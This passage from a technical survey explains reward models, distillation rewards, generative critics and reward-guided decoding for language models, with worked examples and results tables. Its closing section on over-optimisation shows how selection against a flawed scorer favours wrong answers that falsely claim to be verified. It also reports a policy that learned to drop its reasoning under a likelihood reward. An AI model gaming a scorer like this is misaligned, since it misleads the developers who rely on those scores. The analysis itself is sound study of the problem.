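Suppose the student gives "12", "3" and "5" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the teacher gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The rewards are then +0.30 for "12", −1.59 for "3" and −0.59 for "5". Their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.24. This is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, often called the *reverse* KL to distinguish it from the divergence in the other direction. The average reward reaches its maximum of zero when the two distributions are identical.

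A short proof in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) confirms that rewarding sampled tokens this way reduces the divergence. Differentiating the KL divergence gives two terms. One contains the gradient of the student's log-probability, averaged over the student's own tokens, and it vanishes because the probabilities always sum to one. The other is

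$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big],$$

which is a REINFORCE update with $A_t$ as the reward. The software treats $A_t$ as a fixed number, even though it depends on the student's weights.

For a single teacher, this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$, where the reward is the teacher's log-probability and the entropy bonus is the term that subtracts the student's log-probability. If the teacher was trained from the student's starting model, $A_t$ at the beginning of distillation is the implicit reward from DPO, up to the factor $\beta$. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also treats the method as optimising an implicit reward. It adds that the teacher has to rate whatever the student writes, so the teacher's reliability has to be checked on the student's text.

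The teacher could rate every token in the vocabulary instead of only the one drawn. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls this computationally demanding for large vocabularies and describes a compromise in which the teacher rates only the student's most probable tokens. The most common version rates only the sampled token. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) points out a weakness of this version, which is that it acts directly only on tokens the student draws. If the teacher assigns high probability to a token that the student almost never samples, the student may not draw it for a long time.

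Some of the training signal is concentrated on a few tokens. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) minimises $\tfrac12A_t^2$ directly, which gives the same gradient for each sampled token as REINFORCE. In its experiments with Qwen3 models on mathematics, tokens to which the student assigned low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gradient size. The student's and teacher's probabilities were also more likely to differ greatly on these tokens.

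*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the size of the disagreement is unnecessary. Its method, BinaryOPD, gives a token +1 if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does and −1 if lower. In the example, "3" and "5" would both earn −1, although the disagreement over "3" is much larger. This removes outliers, one of Chen and colleagues' complaints about log-ratios.

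In any of these versions, a high reward means that the teacher would have been more likely to write the token. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the rewards encode the teacher's local preference, not a verified outcome. If the teacher is confident in a wrong token, it will reward that token, and the student will at best learn to copy the mistake.

With several teachers, a perfect record of their token preferences is not enough to find the best compromise between them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that this compromise, measured by average reverse KL over whole answers, also depends on what can follow each token. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each open with "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a" they agree on what comes next, but after "b" one gives the next two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the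 other 0.1 and 0.9. By the paper's formula, the student should open with "a" 62.5% of the time. A student that averaged the teachers one token at a time would open with "a" only 50% of the time, so it would more often reach the state where they disagree.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use token log-probabilities as rewards to generate statements that people with different opinions can accept. A language model $\pi_i$, trained or prompted with person $i$'s opinion, represents that person, and the value of a statement $y$ to them is $\beta\log\pi_i(y)$. One version searches for the statement that maximizes the value to the person who values it least. Blair and Larson report that these statements did better for the worst-off person than those from earlier systems. Since log-probabilities are never positive, every added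 token lowers a statement's value or leaves it unchanged, which favors short statements. A prompted model's log-probability may also reflect how ordinary the wording is more than how much the person would agree.

### The probability of a known answer

For many questions developers have a reference answer but no program that can check a new one. A proof in a textbook is one example. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had the policy write some reasoning $z$ and then used the policy's own probability of the reference answer $a^\star$ to reward it. They compared several versions of this reward, including

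$$R_{\text{prob}}=\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z),\qquad R_{\text{log}}=\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z),$$

where $p$ is the prompt. A single pass over the reference answer gives either number, so the policy doesn't need to write an answer of its own during training. The probability is what a right-or-wrong reward would average to if the policy wrote many answers after the same reasoning and only an exact match counted. Using it directly removes the noise from sampling the answer.

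The logarithm matters when the probability is tiny. If better reasoning raises the probability of a long proof from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-20}$, a reward equal to the probability stays practically zero, while a reward equal to its natural logarithm rises by 6.9.

The policy computes its own scores here, so the scores change as it learns. The gradient of $R_{\text{log}}$ therefore combines a REINFORCE term, which makes helpful reasoning more likely, with an ordinary supervised training term on the reference answer.

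On problems with short answers, the likelihood rewards worked about as well as rewards from checking the answer. These are the results on MATH for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the reference answers higher probability, and it equals 1 when that probability is 1.

| Training | Correct, choosing the likeliest tokens | Correct, sampling tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
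| Reward for a right answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

The log-probability reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability for every plausible answer. This lowers its perplexity but makes its sampled answers less accurate. When the model picks the most likely tokens instead of sampling, the differences between the three rewards are small. On another dataset, a Qwen model did slightly better with the right-or-wrong reward (38.3%) than with the log-probability reward (37.9%). All these figures are averages of only two training runs.

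On a set of mathematical proofs, which have long answers, the probability reward left the Llama model's perplexity unchanged at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but so did supervised training without any reasoning. Training with the log-probability reward had shortened the reasoning from 474 tokens to about nine, including formatting, so the model had learned to stop reasoning.

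Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the model tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability when it reasoned longer about a given problem, so rewarding that log-probability would push it towards shorter reasoning. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. First training the model to write reference answers after reasoning also kept the reasoning long, but the results were no better than those of supervised training. In an earlier study, a similar reward eventually beat supervised training on long answers, after about ten times as much training. The log-probability reward is therefore usable for long answers, but there was no sign that it taught useful reasoning within an ordinary compute budget.

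### Verdicts turned into numbers

A generative reward model reads the answers it judges and writes its verdict. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, list it as one of three families, next to models with an added output layer (which they call discriminative) and models trained with DPO. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual way to turn its verdict into a reward. The model reads the prompt, a sampled answer $o$ labeled A and a comparison answer $o_{\text{ref}}$ labeled B, which the policy wrote by always choosing the likeliest token. The reward is the probability that the verdict will be "A":

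$$r(x,o)=\pi_\phi(\text{A}\mid x,o,o_{\text{ref}}).$$

If "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 0 and no other token is plausible, the reward is 0.88. Training uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss to make the label that people chose more probable.

Wang and colleagues trained a generative model and a single-number model on the same preference labels, both starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The generative model was significantly better at ranking answers on two benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train a policy. The comparison somewhat favors the generative model because only that model also learned from people's written reasons for their choices, so its small gain in reinforcement learning is more surprising.

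They attribute the problem to converting the model's verdict into a number. If the model writes out its reasoning and concludes that A is better, the next token is almost certain to be "A", whether the difference was slight or enormous. Rewards therefore cluster near 0 and 1. If every answer in a GRPO group beats the comparison answer, the rewards are nearly identical and the group provides almost no signal, which is the low-variance problem that Razin and colleagues analysed. The probability also measures how certain the model is of its verdict, and a model can be certain that one answer is better even when the difference is trivial.

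Their alternative, RRC, uses only the verdicts. In one version, each answer in a group earns a point for every other answer it beats. In another, each answer is compared with a few "anchor" answers from a fixed model and earns a point for every anchor it beats. The table gives results for a policy that is built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reasons before answering. The columns differ in the size of the reward model.

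| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | MATH-500, 3B | MATH-500, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number model | 30.5 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 | 44.8 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins against the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 47.8 |

Counting wins did better in every column. A majority vote over eight verdicts raised the best AlpacaEval figure to 41.3 but took eight times as much judging computation. Removing the reasoning had no consistent effect, so extreme probabilities may not be the whole explanation.

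Win counts don't show how much better one answer is than another. If one answer in a group of four is excellent and the other three are almost equally poor, a strict ranking still gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Comparing every answer with the same set of anchors helps, because answers of similar quality should beat the same anchors. Wang and colleagues introduce anchors to save computation, but they save it only when there are very few anchors. Comparing all pairs among 16 answers takes 120 verdicts, while comparing each of the 16 with eight anchors takes 128.

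### A critic that reasons first

The same idea can improve the value network in PPO, also called the critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics are hard to train partly because they must produce a value in a single pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and theorists widely believe that one pass through them is too little computation for some problems that an ordinary program solves in reasonable time. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any of those problems. A model that writes intermediate steps does not have the same limit. However, the hard value functions come from a mathematical construction, and predicting success on school or competition problems may not be as hard.

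Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its chance of solving a problem from a partial solution. They estimated the true chance by sampling several continuations of each partial solution. Larger critics that output only a number were about as inaccurate as smaller ones, and their results varied sharply across ten training runs. Critics that reasoned before predicting became more accurate with size, and their results varied less.

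In the Generative Actor-Critic method, the critic writes an assessment of the partial solution that ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by ten. It does this once per segment of the answer, not once per token. The scale is coarse. In the toy model, the value rises from 0.65 to 0.8 after "12", an advantage of 0.15, but the nearest available scores would make the advantage 0.1 or 0.2.

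A value also depends on which policy will finish the solution. GPT-5 estimated values poorly when given too little information about the policy, despite being a much stronger model. Shan and colleagues therefore put the policy's size and recent success rate into the critic's prompt. They used GPT-5 only to write examples of reasoning for the critic to imitate, then trained the critic by reinforcement learning against actual results. Critics that output a single number don't get those examples, so comparing the two kinds doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

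When Shan and colleagues trained policies on mathematics, methods with a critic needed fewer samples than methods without one, and the generative critic did better than the single-number critic in longer runs. They add that a critic is harder to exploit than a reward model, because a value estimate serves as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. This is true if the advantage is the actual final reward minus the estimate. Some methods instead subtract the current estimate from the next one, which depends on the action, so errors in that later estimate can mislead the policy.

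### A Q-function from a model of actions

Suppose we know how often the toy model opens with "12" in answers that turn out right, and how often in answers that turn out wrong. The figures are 92% and 43%. Since 65% of all answers are right, Bayes' rule gives the chance of success after "12":

$$\frac{0.923\times0.65}{0.923\times0.65+0.429\times0.35}=0.8,$$

which is its Q-value. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, build a critic for robots on this principle. It has one model of the actions taken in a state given the eventual return $z$, and another of the returns that are likely in that state:

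$$p(z\mid s,a)\propto p(a\mid s,z)\,p(z\mid s),\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_z z\,p(z\mid s,a).$$

This is a generative classifier in the older sense of Ng and Jordan's comparison, with the return as the label and the action as the input. An ordinary critic learns only from returns, but this network is also trained to predict every recorded action, so it has more to learn from when rewards are rare.

A robot's actions are continuous, and the network that generates them (by gradually turning random noise into an action) doesn't provide exact probabilities. Swerdlow and colleagues use its prediction error as a substitute. The scale of that error is arbitrary, so they add a second loss that pulls $Q$ towards the usual target from the Bellman equation. A language model gives exact token probabilities, so it would not need the substitute.

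A separate network, rather than the critic's action model, proposes several actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest $Q$. On a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a wrench from it, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time within half a million steps. With a conventional critic and the same training recipe, it succeeded about 50% of the time after a million steps.

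They also compared it with BFN, which uses the same kind of action proposals and differs only in the critic. After training on recorded data alone, their method succeeded 98% of the time on one group of tasks and 41% on a set of puzzles, compared with 86% and 32% for BFN. The two methods performed about equally on a task of moving two cubes, at 65% and 66%.

Removing the action-prediction loss reduced success on the wrench task from about 85% to between 45% and 50%. Keeping that loss without connecting the actions to returns gave a success rate of about 70%. So roughly half of the benefit came from learning to predict actions, and the rest came from the link between actions and returns that Bayes' rule uses.

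### Inputs, targets and uses

These models can be classified by the same four questions that were used to distinguish generative from discriminative policies. The critic that reasons has its own row because it estimates values, not rewards.

| Model that supplies the reward or value | Input | Sums to one? | Training target | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit process reward model | Text so far | Yes, over next tokens | Give correct answers a high log-ratio | Rating steps by another model |
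| Teacher in distillation | Text the student has written so far | Yes, over next tokens | Set before distillation begins | Rating the student's tokens |
| Policy with a known answer | Prompt and its own reasoning | Yes, over next tokens | Make the known answer likelier | Writing reasoning and rating it |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and two finished answers | Yes, over verdict tokens | Predict which answer people chose | Comparing answers |
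| Generative critic | Partial solution and facts about the policy | Yes, over its own next tokens | Match the policy's success rate | Estimating values |
| Generative Value Classifier | State and a possible return | Yes, over actions, but the Q-values do not | Predict recorded actions and match target returns | Rating proposed actions |

The rows are easier to tell apart by the model's input than by its output, since by output they would all count as generative. An implicit process reward or a teacher's rating is the probability of the tokens being judged, so it may depend on particular wording in the way Razin and colleagues described. A generative reward model or critic, like an explicit reward model, takes the judged text as input and predicts something else about it.

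Only one row describes a network that writes text and rates it at the same time, and its rating depends on an answer supplied from outside. The other methods use a second model to score the text. They are evidence that a scorer can keep a language model's output layer, but not that a policy can work without a separate scorer.

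## Using scores to choose text at generation time

A scorer can't generate text, but its scores can guide a model that does. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change that model's weights. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and apply the scores while the model generates text, which helps if the model is too expensive to train or if different users want different behaviour from it.

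### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method is *best-of-N*. The sampler generates N answers to the same prompt, the scorer rates each one, and the software returns the answer with the highest score.

In the two-token example, the reference model writes each of the four answers 25% of the time, and "aa" has the highest reward, 2. Best-of-N returns "aa" whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability $1-0.75^N$. For $N \geq 3$, this exceeds 0.534, the probability that the KL-regularised optimum gives to "aa" when $\beta=1$.

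*Soft best-of-N* replaces the final choice with a random draw. It returns answer $y^{(n)}$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp\big(R(x,y^{(n)})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\big(R(x,y^{(m)})/\beta\big)}.$$

| Answers sampled | Chance of "aa", best-of-N | Chance of "aa", soft version with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.439 |
| 16 | 0.990 | 0.512 |
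| No limit | 1 | 0.534 |

The soft version approaches the optimal policy as the number of samples grows, because each answer then appears in proportion to its probability under the reference model. Weighting every copy by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$ gives the answer a share proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, as in the optimal policy. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves this for any bounded reward, assuming that the scorer is accurate.

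The result holds in the limit as N grows, and a close approximation can require a very large N. If the sampler solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will almost never find the solution, however good the scorer is. With a very small $\beta$, such as the 0.002 in the TBRM experiments, the soft version almost always returns the top-scoring sample, so it behaves like ordinary best-of-N at any practical N.

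### Guiding each token

The alternative is to apply the scores at every token. The software multiplies the sampler's probability for each candidate by an exponentiated score, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\exp\big(w\,\rho(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\exp\big(w\,\rho(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $\rho(s,a)$ is the score and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. Adding $w\rho$ to the sampler's logits before the softmax has the same effect.

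Suppose the sampler again gives "12", "3" and "5" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the scorer rates them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. With $w=1$, the multipliers are 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11. The products are 1.480, 0.299 and 0.099. Dividing each by their total of 1.879 gives the new probabilities.

| First token | Before guidance | Score | Guided, $w=1$ | Guided, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.665 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 0.978 |
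| "3" | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.159 | 0.018 |
| "5" | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.004 |

If the scores are the optimal Q-values of KL-regularised training and $w=1/\beta$, the guided sampler is exactly the policy that maximises the training objective. The scorer then has to account for every possible continuation, so guidance moves the planning problem from the sampler to the scorer.

Many guidance methods use a classifier to estimate the chance $p(s,a)$ that the finished text will have some property, then multiply the sampler's probability by $p(s,a)^\lambda$ instead of by an exponential. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) shows that at each token this rule maximises $\lambda$ times the average of $\log p(s,a)$, minus the KL divergence from the original model.

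With $\lambda=1$ the rule is Bayes' rule. If the scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 are the sampler's chances of success after each opening, "12" gets a probability of 0.902, which is the share of the sampler's correct answers that begin with it. The theorem defines $p$ a little differently, as the chance of success when guidance continues to the end. A classifier trained on ordinary text does not estimate this chance, because that text was written without guidance.

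### What it costs to score the candidates

Guidance needs a score for every candidate token, so a scorer that takes the token as input has to run once per candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) estimates that its scorer, a GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters, needs about 0.17 billion operations per candidate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that comes to 17 trillion operations per generated token, about 130 times as many as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model needs.

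Deng and Raffel reduce the computation by scoring only the sampler's most probable tokens, usually the top 20 or 50. Their scorer also processes text from left to right, so it can reuse stored computation for the earlier text and process only the new candidate. The total computation then depends mainly on the size of the sampler.

| Method | Scorer's work | Reported or calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
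| Reward-augmented decoding, top 20 tokens | One evaluation per candidate | 3.4 times GPT-2 Large alone, 1.03 times LLaMA 65B alone |
| GeDi | Two passes per token | 1.9 times GPT-2 Large alone, 1.01 times LLaMA 65B alone |
| Scorer with one output per vocabulary token | One pass per token | About double, if the scorer is as large as the sampler |
| Best-of-N | One evaluation per finished answer | N times the sampler's work, plus the scoring |

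The first two rows come from Deng and Raffel's counts of arithmetic operations. They add that storing and copying the scorer's earlier computations for each candidate uses memory and slows generation. The counts don't include these effects.

### Two language models as a classifier

GeDi gets a classifier's score for the whole vocabulary without a pass for each token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, train a small language model to write two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, depending on a label $c$ or $\bar c$ at the start. If both kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text so far is of the desired kind:

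$$P(c\mid y_{\le t})=\frac{P(y_{\le t}\mid c)}{P(y_{\le t}\mid c)+P(y_{\le t}\mid\bar c)}.$$

Each pass returns probabilities for every possible next token, so two passes, one with each label, are enough to score them all. Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.03 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, it scores 0.75. A word such as "film", which is equally common in both kinds of review, scores 0.5 and gets no boost.

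Krause and colleagues saw the benefit of that cancellation when they used the small model to continue the openings of book chapters. By itself, it tended to turn them into movie reviews, because it had been trained on reviews. When it only supplied scores to GPT2-XL, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, the text still read like a book and had the intended tone. Generating text this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the sampler's internal state with a classifier's gradient.

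GeDi is a generative classifier, as Ng and Jordan use the term. Such classifiers tend to be less accurate than discriminative ones when there is plenty of data, so Krause and colleagues added a loss that rewards correct classification. This improved the small model's classification but made it worse at predicting text. Chen and colleagues give a similar conflict between predicting text and rating it as one reason to use a separate scorer.

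### Reading each candidate

*FUDGE* (2021) applies a discriminative classifier to the text so far together with each candidate token. According to Chang and colleagues, it has been used to complete couplets, keep to a topic and change the formality of translations.

Reward-augmented decoding also runs each candidate through a model, in this case a reward model that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Deng and Raffel trained the reward model to predict the full text's label from every partial text, with more weight on longer ones. They then used it to steer GPT-2 Large away from toxic language. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded the highest toxicity score that a separate classifier gave any of them. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower is better.

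| Method | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.384 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| PPO training | 0.218 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Reward-augmented, $w=10$ | 0.265 | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| Reward-augmented, $w=100$ | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| Reward-augmented, $w=300$ | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.76 |

At $w=100$, guidance produced text that was less toxic than PPO's and about as fluent. The PPO figures come from an earlier paper and an older version of the toxicity classifier, so a small difference between the two methods would mean little.

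The same scorer worked less well with LLaMA models. At $w=100$, the 65-billion-parameter model still had an average highest toxicity of 0.232. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA and the GPT-2 scorer split text into tokens differently. They recommend using a small scorer from the same model family as the sampler.

### One output per token

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, rebuilt Deng and Raffel's scorer so that one pass rates the entire vocabulary. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h(s)$ and scores token $a$ by

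$$\rho(s,a)=\langle h(s),u\rangle+\langle h(s),W e(a)\rangle,$$

where $e(a)$ is a stored vector for the token, and $u$ and $W$ are trained. The first term rates the text so far and the second the change that the token makes.

This layout limits which scores the network can represent. The scores form a table with a row for every possible text so far and a column for every token. If the vectors have $d$ entries, every row is a combination of the same $d$ patterns, while the vocabulary may be 50 or 100 times larger than $d$. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits certain surnames only after certain first names. With enough names, the table needs more than $d$ patterns. A scorer that takes the candidate as input does not have this limit.

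The limit didn't matter for toxicity and sentiment. Even the original scorer had learned a table with fewer than $d$ patterns, though it could have learned a more complicated one. When Troshin and colleagues trained the one-pass version to imitate the original, it matched the original's balance of toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. Training it directly on the labels gave slightly worse results. They also cite a 2024 comparison in which a scorer that reads each candidate worked better, so the one-pass version may not suit every task.

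### An autoregressive reward model

A language model already has one output per token, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use it as the scorer without changing its architecture. Their *autoregressive reward model* $\pi_r$ rates an answer by the sum of its token log-probabilities, like the token-sum scorer of Swamy and colleagues, and learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. The guided sampler then uses

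$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_r(a\mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that the log-probability of $\pi_r$ can represent any reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, as DPO's log-ratio can. This result applies to the probabilities of whole answers, which the rule above only approximates because it rescales probabilities at every token.

In the two-token example, suppose the base model has no preference, $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy, and $1/\beta=2$. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole answers and rescaling once would make 79% of answers start with "a". Squaring and rescaling one token at a time gives only 70%, because the choice of first token does not account for squaring also making the better ending after "a" more likely.

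GenARM's approximation worked well in practice. On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers 48% of the time and those of a DPO-trained model 45% of the time, effectively a tie. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, using a sampler and a scorer with 7 billion parameters each. Transfer-Q, which samples a short continuation after each of ten candidates before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds and lost to GenARM in 66% of comparisons.

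A scorer can also guide a much larger model. With GenARM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer guided a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, closing more than 70% of the gap in win rate between that model and its DPO-trained version. GenARM beat best-of-16 with a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model at all three sampler sizes, though it generated only one answer per prompt.

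Because the scorers are separate from the sampler, developers can combine several of them, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and weight them differently for each user. *PARM* (2025) builds on this method. According to *UniARM* (2026), *PARM* does so by mixing preference-specific parameters inside a single reward model.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Ordinary reward models are trained only on finished answers, but ARGS, a method from 2024, uses one to rate each partial answer. In the GenARM experiments, ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer.

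Theorem 1 of *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) states that a reward model can fit preferences between finished answers perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. For instance, it could score every partial answer zero and give the full reward at the last token. Guidance would then have no effect until the answer was almost finished.

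A real network won't necessarily behave so badly, since it may generalise sensibly to partial answers. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries, most of them cut short, by asking two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of the complete summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of those cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. These figures are very rough, with about ten pairs at each length, but they give no sign that the model's scores were useful for comparing partial summaries.

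Their remedy is to train on partial answers, treating each beginning of a preferred answer as preferred to the equally long beginning of the rejected one. People never compared these fragments, and the opening of a good answer may be worse than the opening of a bad one. Still, Lemma 2 shows that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two fragments' scores determines the probability that the first continues into the preferred answer.

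That probability is sensible to measure, but optimal guidance requires a different quantity. In the two-token example, "aa" earns 2, "ab" earns 0, and any answer that starts with "b" earns 1. People prefer "aa" to a "b" answer 73% of the time and "ab" to a "b" answer 27% of the time. If the two endings are equally common in the training answers, these average to 50%, so both openings get the same score and guidance favors neither. The optimal policy opens with "a" 61% of the time, because it can then choose the good ending.

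Rashid and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their guided sampler gives each token a probability proportional to the ratio of two policies, one optimised for answers of the current length and the other for answers one token shorter. The sampler does not match any single policy trained on whole answers. An exact match would require summing over all possible continuations, which is also the obstacle to converting a sequence scorer into a sampler.

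Like Q-values, the scores depend on which model finishes the answer. Controlled decoding, an alternative that Rashid and colleagues tested, trains its scorer on continuations from the model it will guide, but the scorer needs retraining whenever that model changes.

The table gives the average reward from a separate reward model that rates whole answers. Each average covers 100 prompts, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.31.

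| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, scorer trained on finished answers | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Scorer trained on partial answers | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training on partial answers helped on summaries and UltraFeedback, but the gain on dialogue was within the noise. Some of the improvement came from drawing tokens at random, whereas ARGS always takes the top-scoring one. When the new scorer was also used to pick the top-scoring token, it reached 2.06 on summaries.

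Best-of-10 did much better than guidance on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 also preferred its answers on both. It had the advantage of scoring only finished text. It also needed more computation, adding nine times the sampler's own, while guidance added about half the sampler's own when the sampler was Llama-2-7B. These results and GenARM's win over best-of-16 come from different scorers and samplers, so neither method is better in general.

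### When more selection makes answers worse

Every method so far assumes that a higher score means a better answer. But a scorer rates some answers too highly, and the harder a method selects for high scores, the more often it will pick those answers. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

Suppose 65% of a sampler's answers are correct, and the scorer gives each of these 1 point. Another 34% are plainly wrong and get 0. The last 1% are wrong but include a confident claim that the result is verified, and the scorer mistakenly gives each of them 2.

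| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 95% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% |

The score keeps rising as N increases, but the true success rate peaks at N = 4. By N = 64, the selected answers are worse than a single random sample. A scorer with this flaw would still do very well on an ordinary accuracy test, because the flaw affects only one answer in a hundred.

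Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first scaling study of this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. For best-of-N, the true reward followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original sampler, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and then falls. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a different formula. Larger scorers allowed more improvement before the decline.

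Best-of-N stays fairly close to the sampler's distribution. Its KL divergence from the sampler is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. Guidance and training have no such limit, because they can shift the probabilities a little at every token of a long answer.

The guidance experiments contain hints of the same problem. With ten candidates per token, the average reward for Rashid and colleagues' summaries fell from 3.88 to 2.65 when they raised the guidance strength from 2 to 2.5. With 15 candidates, the same change raised the reward from 2.21 to 2.88, so the pattern isn't consistent. Deng and Raffel found a different problem. Toxicity kept falling under the strongest guidance, even according to the separate classifier, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive. Their scorer was trained only on toxicity, so fluency depended entirely on the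 sampler's probabilities, which count for less as guidance gets stronger.

Over-optimisation can also occur without an explicit reward model, when a single network both writes and scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a second 2024 paper led by Rafailov, tested DPO and two related methods and found that the policies got worse as they moved further from the reference model, often before finishing one pass through the data. The errors are in what a network infers from limited preferences, whether that network is a separate reward model or the policy itself.

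A separate scorer makes the problem easier to control. Developers can lower N or the guidance strength for the next prompt, whereas if they train a policy too long, they have to go back to an earlier version. Best-of-N also draws all its text from the original sampler, so the text does not drift away from the scorer's training data as it can in reinforcement learning.

Choosing the right N still requires a measure of quality other than the scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved that best-of-N can do well if N suits the scorer's accuracy, but that it over-optimises when N is too large. They also proposed a more cautious selection rule whose results do not get worse as N grows.
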